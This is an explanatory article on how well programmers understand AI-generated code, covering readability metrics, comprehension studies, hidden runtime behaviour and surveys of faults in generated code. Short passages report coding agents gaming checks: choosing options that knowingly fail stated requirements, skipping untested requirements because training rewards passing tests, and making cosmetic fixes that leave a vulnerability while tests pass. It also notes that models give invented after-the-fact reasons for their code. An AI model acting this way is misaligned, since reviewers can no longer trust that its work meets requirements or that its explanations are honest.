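# Can programmers still understand the AI-generated code they accept?

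## What does it take to understand a program?

Source code is the text of a computer program, written in a language such as Python or Java, which other software turns into instructions for a machine. Anyone who wants to fix, extend or check a program has to read that text and work out what will happen when it runs. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) cites studies in which developers spent between 58% and 70% of their time trying to understand code. Until recently, people wrote nearly all code. Language models now write much of it, and the programmer who accepts it into a project may be the first person to read it, or may not read it at all.

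A language model produces code in the same way as it produces other text. Its developers train it on large collections of writing, public code included, until it predicts well how a text continues. To generate a program, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The standard measure of how unexpected a token is, which Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, apply to source code, is its surprisal:

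$$s_i = -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. This loop does not run the program. A coding agent is a language model that can also edit files, run commands and tests, and deliver a finished change.

How much a person reads before accepting generated code depends on how it arrives. In an editor, the tool suggests the next line or two as the programmer types, and the programmer can accept with one keystroke. A larger change usually comes as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the project. A programmer can also give an agent a whole task, see that the tests pass, and merge the result largely unread. The code then stays in the project,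 and *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) points out that people usually still have to review, change, debug and maintain it.

### Readable, understood, correct

It is easy to run together three properties here. Readability belongs to the text: how easily a person can get through the names, symbols and layout. Comprehension belongs to the reader, who has it when they can say what the program does, predict its behaviour and change it without breaking it. Correctness is a match between the program and its specification, the statement of what it must do. Take this function:

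```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Consider a two-line function, clearly named, that identifies leap years by testing whether the year is divisible by four. It is easy to read, but it is wrong. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one and 2100 will not be, yet the function returns "true" for both. It is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer who tries it on familiar dates will find no errors. A reader can understand both lines completely and still miss the fault, because spotting it requires knowledge of the calendar.

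Readable code can also be hard to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of four short lines from an Android program that fetch the cookies for a web address and attach them to a request. The names are good, and the code would score well on every readability measure of the time. But a developer who has never used that cookie library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookies might raise an error, return nothing, or change something elsewhere.

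### Two scores for complexity

Static analysis tools inspect source code without running it and compute scores meant to flag difficult code. Thomas McCabe introduced one such score, cyclomatic complexity, in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which for a simple function equals the number of decision points plus one. SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking tools, later introduced another score, cognitive complexity. The company considers McCabe's measure a good guide to how hard code is to test but a poor one to how hard it is to maintain.

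Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, set out its three rules. Constructs that merely abbreviate several statements cost nothing. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, costs a point. A loop or condition inside another costs an extra point for every level of nesting. The function below counts the overdue loans in a library:

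```python
def count_overdue(loans, today):
    overdue = 0
    for loan in loans:              # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +1
        if not loan.returned:       # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +2
            if loan.due < today:    # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +3
                overdue += 1
    return overdue
```

Three conditions nested one inside another have a cyclomatic complexity of 3 + 1 = 4 and a cognitive complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three conditions one after another would also have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but a cognitive complexity of only 3. Muñoz Barón and colleagues show a "switch" statement, which picks one of several branches by the value of a variable, with a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a cognitive complexity of 1.

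Neither score depends on the code's names or meaning. Renaming `overdue` to `q7` would leave both scores unchanged, as would changing `<` to `>`, even though the function would then count the wrong loans.

### How people build a readability model

Readability models use more of the text. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) describes the usual way to build one. Several developers rate a set of snippets, and researchers combine the ratings into one verdict per snippet. They then train a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into classes, to reproduce those verdicts from measurable features of the text. The paper criticizes this approach because combining the ratings discards the disagreement among the developers.

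In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) used ratings from 120 people to build an early model of how readable people find code. The model used simple, local features such as line lengths, loops, operators, blank lines, and comments. They reported that it was 80% effective at predicting people's judgments, better than the average human rater. However, the snippets averaged about ten lines, and, as De Silva and colleagues note, Buse and Weimer had deliberately stripped out context and algorithmic difficulty. The model therefore measured only surface readability. Later researchers added visual layout, the vocabulary of names and comments, and larger samples.

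These models do not generalize well. *Back to the Future* is a recent attempt to do better, using a linear formula over eleven features. Some are old ones, such as the length of the longest line. Others use the surprisal of names and values under a small code model, on the theory that readers will not expect names to which the model assigns a low probability. Wang and Barr tested the formula on six collections with 1,100 human-rated samples. They compared rankings by Spearman correlation, where 1 means that a model and people rank the snippets in the same order and 0 means no relation. Their formula averaged 0.63 or 0.64, depending on the test. The best older model averaged 0.53, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they simply asked for a score, averaged 0.54.

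That lead deserves some caution, since they considered all six collections when choosing the eleven features, and their model came first on only one, their own set of 17 programs. The variation behind the averages is more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement with human raters ranged from 0.21 on Buse and Weimer's snippets to 0.76 on the set of 17. It usually detected crude damage, lowering its score for 95.5% of the altered versions when Wang and Barr stripped comments, garbled names or squashed the layout of Java code. It was less reliable on ordinary code. For one three-statement snippet that people had ranked near the bottom of its collection, it pointed out the one-letter name, the unexplained true/false values and the overlong last line, but still gave the snippet 18 points out of 20.

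In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers labelled 120 AI-generated snippets, and the scores from existing readability models matched their labels only to a limited degree. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) used a readability model and found generated and human code broadly comparable, but that comparison relies on scores that only loosely match human opinion.

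### Measuring comprehension

Finding out whether people understand code takes an experiment, which is more work than asking them whether it looks readable. Researchers ask participants to work out a program's output by hand, answer questions about its behaviour, fill in deleted parts, find a bug or make a change, then record their answers and how long they took. Some also track where participants look, or measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or electrodes on the scalp (EEG). *CogAdapt* (2026) explains that combining these methods is appealing because brain signals indicate how hard someone is working, and eye tracking shows which part of the code they were looking at.

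How programmers make sense of code depends on what they already know. Someone new to the code works from the bottom up, reading line by line, grouping lines into chunks that each have a purpose, and combining the chunks into a plan. Someone who knows this kind of program can start with a plan they expect and look for the parts of the code that confirm it.

Scalabrino and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether any score can stand in for all this. They took 50 methods (functions that belong to a class) from ten Java and Android systems and recruited 63 people, including 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers. Each participant studied up to eight methods, and could browse the surrounding code and the web before clicking either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who said they understood then answered three questions without seeing the code: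 what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the project was for, and why the method used some outside component. The researchers compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity and the known readability measures.

None of the 121 metrics correlated more than weakly with understanding. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 73 metrics remained, and 51 of those had no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.16, which meant that answers were slightly worse for methods whose parts shared more vocabulary, even though shared vocabulary is supposedly a good quality.

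Trockman and colleagues had reanalysed an earlier, smaller release of the data, expecting a combination of metrics to succeed where single ones failed. They found a small but statistically significant signal. Scalabrino and colleagues found the same improvement in the larger data set but judged it too small to use. Their best combined model was off by about one question out of three on average, and the best classifier was wrong a third of the time when predicting whether a reader would get at least two answers right.

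Complexity scores do better at predicting time. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations, and correlated cognitive complexity with whatever each experiment had measured:

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Snippets | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
| Readers' own ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
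| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity (fMRI) | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

If the score worked perfectly, the time figure would be strongly positive and the others strongly negative. A likely reason for the split between time and answers, according to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, is that people slow down on a difficult snippet until they get it right. A high score would then indicate that careful reading will take longer, but it would be little help in predicting how well someone reading in a hurry will understand the code. The snippets were also small and simple. In nine of the ten data sets, the median cognitive complexity was 4 or less, below that of the library function above.

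The link is weak partly because much of what makes code hard to understand is outside the text, in libraries, the business the program serves, and the reader. In Scalabrino's data, different people reading the same method varied slightly more in their answers than the same person did across different methods. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, conclude that understandability is a relation between a reader and a piece of code, which no formula over the code alone can capture. Using a language model as the reader only partly helps. The models they tested matched professional developers fairly well and students much less, and telling a model to answer as a student did not reliably improve the match.

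Asking readers whether they understood a program is also not enough. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, tabulate 440 of Scalabrino's evaluations. Participants claimed to have understood the method in 304 of them, but in 89 of those (29%) they then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. In follow-up interviews with five experienced developers, three said they had understood a particular method that handles typed characters. When the interviewers asked for a precise description, one of the three found that he could not say why the method contained a loop.

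### What code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the team merges it. Finding faults is the obvious purpose and the easiest to count, but reviewers also raise questions about specification and design. A colleague reading the library function might ask whether a loan due today is overdue, which the author may never have considered. They might also ask whether the database should do the counting, or whether the reports module already does it, which could save the team from keeping two versions of one rule. Whatever the answers, a second person now knows where the rule about overdue loans is and can repair it when the author is on holiday. Reviews also teach newcomers how a team writes code and record who decided to accept it. Sometimes the law is another reason for review. Wang and Barr point to legal and regulatory requirements that people audit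 software before it goes into use.

Automatic scores are also most likely to work in code review, because a reviewer usually has an old and a new version to compare. De Silva and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict how well people understand a single snippet often did no better than naive guessing. Models trained to predict which of two snippets people found easier on the whole beat the naive baselines in 96.8% of the configurations tested. The 38 practitioners they surveyed also preferred comparisons for review, and wanted each comparison to come with reasons and suggested changes.

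Even with a better score, software would not fulfil most of the purposes of review. When a colleague writes a change, at least one person more or less understands it before the review begins, and the reviewer can ask that person why a line is there. The reviewer may be the only person who works out what a change does if an agent wrote it. Software can check that change for faults, but the team will know the code only if somebody reads it.

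## What does generated code hide about how it runs?

A programmer who writes `sorted(names)` gets a sorted list without seeing how the sorting works. The call is an abstraction, a description that leaves out detail, and nobody could write a large program without abstractions. But because of them, the text of a program never fully shows its execution behaviour: the order of its steps, the time and memory they take, its network calls, its errors and its side effects.

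A request such as "fetch and store the customers' balances" leaves most decisions to the model, which doesn't mark the ones it made. If the generated code treats a failed lookup as a zero balance, the programmer can't ask its author why, as they could with a colleague's code. The model will explain the line on request, but it writes that explanation afterwards and may give a good reason where there was none. The code also calls libraries, collections of ready-made functions, whose behaviour isn't shown in the code itself.

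The contrast is weaker for old code, since programmers forget why they wrote it, change jobs and paste in snippets from the web. But a programmer who searches the web can often see where a snippet came from and finds it among comments and discussion, as Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* The code-generating tools they studied returned only the code.

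### Ten lines that fetch balances

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that fetches every customer's balance from a bank's web service and stores it, and gets this:

```python
def fetch_and_store_balances(customer_ids, db):
    balances = {}
    for cid in customer_ids:
        try:
            account = db.get_account(cid)
            reply = requests.get(BANK_URL + account.number)
            balances[cid] = reply.json()["balance"]
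        except Exception:
            balances[cid] = 0
    return balances
```

For each customer, the function looks up the account in the company's database, then fetches the balance from the bank's server using `requests`, a popular Python library for web calls. If anything goes wrong, it records zero. The names are clear, and both complexity scores are low. The loop and the `except` clause are two decision points, so the cyclomatic complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. For cognitive complexity, the loop adds one point and the `except` clause, nested one level deeper, adds two, for a total of 3.

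A careful reader can find two serious faults from the code alone. The function collects the balances in memory and returns them, but never writes them to the database. It also turns every failure into a balance of zero, so a failure looks the same as an empty account.

The running time is harder to see. If a database query takes 5 milliseconds and a call to the bank takes 200, then 1,000 customers take

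$$1{,}000 \times (0.005 + 0.200) = 205 \text{ seconds}$$

A programmer who tries the function on three customers waits about 0.6 seconds and notices nothing wrong. An experienced reviewer may recognise the query inside the loop, a common cause of slow programs, and replace the 1,000 queries with a single one. That would save only about five seconds. The other 200 seconds come from the calls to the bank on line 6, which takes forty times as long as line 5 although the two lines look much alike. Making twenty of these calls at once would cut the 200 seconds to about 10, if the bank's server allows it.

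Other problems depend on how `requests` behaves. Unless the programmer sets a time limit, a call can wait indefinitely for an unresponsive server, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) notes of a similar line in a public project. One stalled call would stop the whole run. The library also does not raise an exception just because the server replies with an error. If the company's access to the bank expires halfway through, the bank sends an error message instead of a balance, line 7 finds no balance, and every remaining customer gets a zero.

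The `except` clause also hides mistakes in the program itself. Python does not look up a name until it runs the line that uses it. If `BANK_URL` is undefined, line 6 fails for every customer and the function returns 1,000 zeros with no error message. It also finishes in five seconds, so it looks fast.

| Problem | Where a person can find it |
|---|---|
| The function stores nothing | In the ten lines |
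| A failure looks like a zero balance | In the ten lines |
| Each customer costs a separate database query | In the ten lines, if the reader knows what `get_account` does |
| A stalled call can wait forever | In the documentation of `requests` |
| An error reply raises no exception | In the documentation of `requests` |
| `BANK_URL` may not exist | In the rest of the file, or with static analysis |
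| 1,000 customers take 205 seconds | In a realistic run, or from the known time of each call |
| The bank may refuse so many calls in a row | In the bank's terms, or in a realistic run |

A simple test would replace the bank with a stand-in that always replies "100", then check that the function returns 100. The test would pass without checking the database or what happens when the bank fails.

To find the rest of these problems, developers have to read documentation or watch the program run, and they report doing less of both when they work with AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compared developers' ratings of 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. Searching documentation or forums dropped the most, by 1.73 points. Stepping through code with a debugger, which runs a program one line at a time, dropped by 1.23. The respondents also said they more often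 lost track of what their code was supposed to do when using AI. These are self-reports, and the respondents reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs.

### Decisions the prompt leaves open

Much smaller requests also leave decisions open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) notes that a request for a function to compute the volume of a sphere does not cover a negative radius. A request for the smallest number in a list does not specify whether the function may reorder the list while searching, which matters to any other part of the program that uses the list. Mitsui observes that a requirement detailed enough to settle every such question would be the program itself.

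*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but behave differently for some input. Using zero for a failed lookup meets these conditions. The missing storage doesn't qualify as an implicit assumption because the programmer asked for storage and the code fails to provide it.

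In Wu's main example, a prompt asks for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, the string that keeps the user logged in. The generated program is fewer than a dozen lines long. It scrambles passwords with MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to guess. It also issues tokens that never expire and keeps sessions only in memory, so a restart would log everyone out. A test that tries one right and one wrong password would pass whether the program used MD5 or a secure method.

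Across 180 tasks, Wu found 676 implicit assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. In 86% of the tasks, the code relied on an assumption about its input, such as that a list was not empty. Assumptions about how to report errors appeared in 81% of tasks, ones that affected performance in 76%, and ones about the form of the output in 75%. Only 3% involved security and 4% involved stored data, though Wu attributes this to the choice of tasks. Wu also made the prompts ambiguous on purpose, so the average applies to vague requests and is weak evidence about careful ones.

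Generating a program several times and comparing the versions often fails to reveal that the request was ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), by Richter and Papadakis, tested this approach. According to Mitsui's summary of the results, models tend to settle on one interpretation and keep to it. They settled on a wrong one in 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, and in 18% to 32% of those in the newer LiveCodeBench. Making the prompts vaguer raised the rate by up to 5.5 times.

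*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a case from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The library silently converted one kind of table data into another, and the correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude instead left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. It spent 30 to 50 steps on each of five attempts and submitted this wrong fix every time, so a programmer who ran the agent again for a second opinion would have got the same answer. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way in its own five attempts.

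Generated tests often miss the decision as well. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one open question and two reference programs that differed only in their answer to it. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the same requirements. In 42.7% of the sets, no test told the two programs apart, so passing them didn't show which answer the code contained. The figure ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models.

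Asking a model to criticise the finished work did little better. Given the requirement, tests and code, it named the open question in 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked it to look for ambiguities in the requirement instead, it named the question in all 30. But those reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted question, so a reader would still have to work out which ones mattered.

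Stating a requirement does not guarantee that the code meets it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a stated requirement in their reasoning, then choose one that does not. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that an agent may skip an unstated requirement it has recognised because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and because the instructions built into coding agents often call for minimal changes. In such cases the agent's log may contain the rejected option, but a reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell that the agent considered it.

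### From request to program

People also cannot easily tell how much detail a model needs. They have to describe a program at a level of detail that the system will turn into the right code, a problem researchers call abstraction matching. Older systems often made a mismatch obvious by failing to interpret the request. Sarkar and colleagues call the newer version of the problem "fuzzy", because a language model accepts anything from a one-sentence description of an application to step-by-step instructions. Unlike a compiler, it will also produce a plausible program from a request too vague to determine one. Sarkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig in which 31 programmers wrote requests for a code generator, and about 60% of the requests were too vague for a human expert to implement.

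In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) watched 24 people try to analyse spreadsheets by typing requests. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, wrote Python for each request, and the participants saw only the result. In one task, they had to find how many Super Bowls, the annual championship games of American football, New Orleans had won. For several participants, Codex wrote code that counted the games New Orleans had hosted, which gave a believable but wrong answer.

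In another task, one of these participants asked for each astronaut's average flight time per mission. The model wrote a list of figures (1653.5, 190, 167 and so on) instead of code to calculate them. Someone looking only at the spreadsheet would have seen a complete column of averages, but anyone reading the code could easily see that it didn't calculate them.

The researchers gave some participants a translation of the code into plain-language steps that they could edit and run again. For the football question, the steps began by selecting the rows where the host city was New Orleans, which exposed the error. The translations made no significant difference to the number of attempts people needed or to their ratings of workload and usability, but people who had them were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it. The study used a model that is now several generations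 old, so its error rates are out of date, but such translations still have the same limits. An accurate translation of the balance function would mention the zero and include no step for storage, but it would not mention that `requests` sets no time limit, because that is not in the code.

### Behaviour outside the text

Errors are the easiest to hide, since a single clause can suppress them. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues show an example from ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added lines that load a data file and ignore any failure. If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data. The same lines also open the file without specifying its text encoding, the rule that maps bytes to characters. Python then uses a default that can vary between computers, so accented letters that load correctly on a developer's laptop may be garbled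 on a server.

Defaults also determine what happens when a network call fails. Some libraries repeat the call automatically, and others give up at once. Repeating a request for an account balance is harmless, but repeating a payment request may charge the customer twice if the first payment went through and only the reply got lost. The sequence of calls can matter just as much. If a function charges a card and then records the order, a crash between the two steps leaves the customer charged with no order recorded.

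Shared state, meaning data that several parts of a program can change, can be almost invisible. If a Python function begins `def add_loan(loan, loans=[])`, Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and every call that doesn't supply a list adds to that same one. The line looks as if it gives each of those calls a new empty list, so a reader may not notice that a second borrower can end up with the first borrower's loans.

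Concurrency, where a program does several things at once, can cause timing errors. If two tasks both read a counter at 10, add one and write back 11, one of the additions is lost. This happens only when the tasks overlap, and a test may run hundreds of times without showing it. Running the bank calls in parallel could cause a similar problem in the balance function, because whether twenty tasks can safely share one `db` connection depends on the database library.

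Programs that return identical answers can use very different amounts of time and memory. Wu gives the example of finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The generated solution stores the numbers it has already checked, so it needs extra memory but goes through the list only once. A program that compares every pair needs almost no extra memory, but may make about 500 billion comparisons for a list of a million numbers. Both programs finish instantly on the ten numbers a programmer might use as a test.

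The security of code often depends on settings it leaves out. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot suggests code for an encrypted connection but doesn't specify a version of the encryption protocol. The connection may then use an outdated, insecure version. The line looks complete to anyone who doesn't know the option exists. The flaw appeared when the file contained old, disabled code with the same fault. In experiments with 1,000 such files, defect rates reached 58.17%, and telling the coding assistants tested to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

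Finally, a call may refer to something that does not exist. Sarkar and colleagues quote a developer who accepted the field name `accessTokenSecret` from Copilot when the correct one was `accessSecret`, and spent a long time looking for the problem. Both names look plausible to someone new to the library. In the Firecrawl project, the coding agent Devin added a call that passed an undefined variable, `cache`. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues report that the call would fail whenever the program reached it, and that a maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

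### Catalogues of faults

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic catalogue of faults in generated code, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*. They examined 333 faulty Python functions written by the models CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, and sorted the faults into ten patterns. They gave about 38% of the functions more than one label.

| Pattern | Share of labels | What goes wrong |
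|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 20.77% | The code does a different task |
| Missing corner case | 15.27% | It works except for unusual inputs |
| Silly mistake | 9.57% | It has, for example, two identical branches |
| Hallucinated object | 9.57% | It uses something that nobody has defined |
| Incomplete generation | 9.57% | It stops early or does nothing |
| Wrong attribute | 8.55% | It asks an object for a property it lacks |
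| Non-prompted consideration | 8.15% | It adds a step nobody requested |
| Prompt-biased code | 6.52% | It works only for the example in the prompt |
| Syntax error | 6.11% | It is not valid Python |
| Wrong input type | 5.91% | It gives a function the wrong kind of data |

Errors that leave generated code running and looking sensible are more troublesome than syntax errors, which stop the program at once. Asked for code that returns a program's command-line options as one string, Codex added `sorted` to the last line, which put the options in alphabetical order. The word is easy to read, but a reader will spot the fault only by comparing the line with the request, which didn't mention sorting. Another function, meant to check whether an address belonged to the user's own computer, recognised `localhost` and the usual numeric addresses but missed the computer's own name.

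All three models predate ChatGPT, so the percentages are out of date. Tambon and colleagues also drew their sample from functions that had failed their tests, so a fault that the tests missed could enter the catalogue only if the same function also failed for another reason.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues studied newer code in actual use, drawing on 302,600 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects. Each commit was marked as coming from one of five AI coding tools. They ran static analysis on each file before and after the change, and attributed any new problem on a changed line to the AI. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 85.9% of the reported problems in it were real.

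Overly broad exception handling, the problem in the balance function, was the most common. It occurred 41,374 times and made up 14.9% of all problems in Python code. Undefined names occurred 23,856 times but were heavily concentrated, since all the correctness problems came from only 1,650 commits. "Code smells", features that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3% of the total. The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed.

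*AIRA* (2026) claims that generated code is particularly prone to failing quietly, and that human developers do not suppress errors at the same rate or in the same form. The counts of broad exception handling fit the first claim but cannot confirm the second, because Liu, Widyasari and colleagues did not count the same problems in commits by people. Their tools also look for fixed patterns. Static analysis can flag line 8 of the balance function for catching every exception, but a general-purpose rule cannot determine that the function was supposed to store something.

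Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used a detector to guess which known bugs a language model had written. It flagged 10.79% of the bugs from a public database of security flaws and 5.56% of those from an automated testing service. These figures are weak evidence that generated code causes few bugs, because the researchers had no record of which code a model had written. The detector probably missed a good deal of generated code, since it found less and less of it in active projects between 2021 and 2025, a period in which companies reported writing large shares of their code with AI.

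Faults that pass tests have to be found another way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 170 confirmed security failures by coding agents and sorts them by whether the agent omitted a protection, provided an inadequate one or introduced a new weakness. Omitted protections were the largest group. In the most common kind of omission, the agent renamed variables or added an input-length check but left the dangerous call unchanged.

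## Is generated code harder to read than human code?

Recent language models write short, self-contained functions that score about as well for readability as functions written by people. Results are more mixed for security, changes to whole files, and agents' attempts to tidy existing code. Most of this evidence comes from automated scoring tools, and very little comes from people who read the code.

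*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), an early experiment with 21 people, also found that code from GitHub Copilot was comparable in complexity and readability to code by human pair programmers, based on static analysis and human annotators. But eye tracking showed that programmers looked less at the generated code, and Al Madi warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *An Eye for AI*, a later eye-tracking study of 35 professional and student developers, reports that they never looked at about half of the suggestions.

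### Five models on 2,735 tasks

The main evidence on recent models is *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, by Ye, Ran, Xu and Zhou. For human code, they took 1,000 Python functions from a 2021 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of public software projects, made before language models were in wide use. Each function came with a description of at least ten words, which two of the researchers rewrote as a plain request. They also took 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, each with its most upvoted Python solution from before 2022. All the human functions had between 5 and 100 lines.

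GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen 3.5 then wrote their own versions. On LeetCode, about 95% of the generated programs passed the site's tests, and Ye and colleagues dropped the rest. The World of Code functions had no tests, so nobody knows how many of the generated versions worked. This left 13,263 pairs, each with one generated and one human program for the same task.

The researchers scored the generated and human-written functions with their own readability model. To build it, they started with 61 features from older models, covering wording, layout, information density and the visual shape of the code, and kept those that best predicted human judgments of 360 snippets. The table shows the share of tasks where the generated function scored higher than the human one.

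| Model | World of Code | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |

Across all the pairs, generated code scored slightly better for readability than human code. The difference was statistically significant, but with 13,263 pairs almost any difference would be. The effect size was r = 0.104, where 0 means no difference and 0.1 counts as small. Scores for generated code also varied more from task to task than scores for human code.

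The kind of task mattered far more than whether a person or a model wrote the code. Human functions averaged −0.15 on World of Code and about 3.15 on LeetCode, a gap of 3.3 points. Generated and human code differed by 0.37 points on World of Code and 0.10 on LeetCode. Ye and colleagues suggest that puzzles leave a model little to improve because they have clear specifications and well-known solutions. The human LeetCode answers were also unusually strong because other programmers had voted for them, whereas the functions from working projects had not been selected this way.

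### Different problems behind similar scores

To find out what made the code hard to read, Ye and colleagues paired the human code for each task with the highest-scoring of its five generated versions, and sampled 500 pairs each from World of Code and LeetCode. Choosing the best of five helped the generated code considerably. It scored higher in 405 of the World of Code pairs and 328 of the LeetCode pairs. Two of the researchers then read the pairs and labelled the problems in whichever version had scored lower. They applied 221 labels to human code and 144 to generated code.

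| Problem | Share of labels on human code | Share of labels on generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Excessive complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |
| Unexplained numbers or text values | 3% | 6% |
| Duplicated code | 3% | 1% |
| Redundant comments | 1% | 17% |

Here is an invented pair with some of these problems. Both functions compute the fee for a late library book. One is in the style that the researchers criticised in generated code:

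```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    # Check if days_late is at most 3
    if days_late <= 3:
        fee = 0
    else:
        # Multiply days_late by 0.25
        fee = days_late * 0.25
        # Check if fee is more than 8
        if fee > 8:
            fee = 8
    # Store and return the final fee
    final_fee = fee
    return final_fee
```

The other has faults more typical of people:

```python
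def late_fee(d):
    return 0 if d <= 3 else min(d * 0.25, 8)
```

Given the same input, both functions return the same fee. The long one has comments that repeat the code and an unnecessary variable, `final_fee`. The short one has a one-letter name and puts the whole rule on one line. In both, the reader has to guess that 3 is a grace period and 8 is a maximum charge. A readability score might well rate them similarly, although a reviewer would ask for different changes to each.

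The researchers also found three problems in generated code that were not on their original list. Some functions had several variables doing the same job, and some had blank lines where the logic did not divide. Others called an outside library, real or invented, with no explanation of what it was for.

These labels cover only generated functions that scored worse than a person's version. They show what tends to be wrong with those functions, but they do not show that generated code is usually too complex.

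### Asking for readable code

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the prompt makes a difference. They took 328 small problems from two public test sets and wrote 16 prompts for each. One prompt contained only a minimal description of the task. Seven more each added a single element to it:

- a description of the desired style, such as naming and comments
- constraints, meaning things the code should avoid
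- the function signature, which gives the function's name, its parameters and their types
- a precise account of the input and output
- examples of inputs with their outputs
- the category of the problem
- a persona for the model to adopt

Another prompt contained all seven elements, and the last seven each left one out. The researchers sent the resulting 5,248 prompts to Claude 4.6 and kept the 5,024 programs that passed their tests.

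Adding a style description or constraints to the minimal prompt made the code score as more readable, but removing either from the full prompt had no detectable effect. The signature had a detectable effect only when it was removed from the full prompt. Examples and personas had no detectable effect in either test.

A programmer who writes short prompts could try adding a sentence or two about style, but shouldn't expect much from it. All seven elements together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability scores. Other factors, probably including the difficulty of the problem and chance, accounted for the rest. For the individual elements, Ye and colleagues give p-values, which indicate whether an effect is likely to be real but not how large it is. The test is also partly circular, because an instruction about comments and formatting changes the same features that the readability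 model counts. The score can therefore rise whether or not a person would find the code easier to follow.

### What the scores miss

The readability model classified 74% to 78% of the 360 rated snippets correctly, depending on how many features it used. That error rate matters because random mistakes pull any comparison towards a tie. Suppose generated code were really the more readable in 70% of pairs, and the model picked the wrong winner in a quarter of all pairs. It would then report

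$$0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

or 60%. Some of the near-equality in the results could come from a blunt instrument.

The mistakes may not be random, either. Wang and Barr did not test this model, but they found large blind spots in several older models that supplied its features. When they shortened or scrambled the names in Python code, one older model lowered its score for only 47% of the altered versions and another for 44%. In Java, a model that gives particular weight to wording did so for 24%. Wang and Barr also describe a compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

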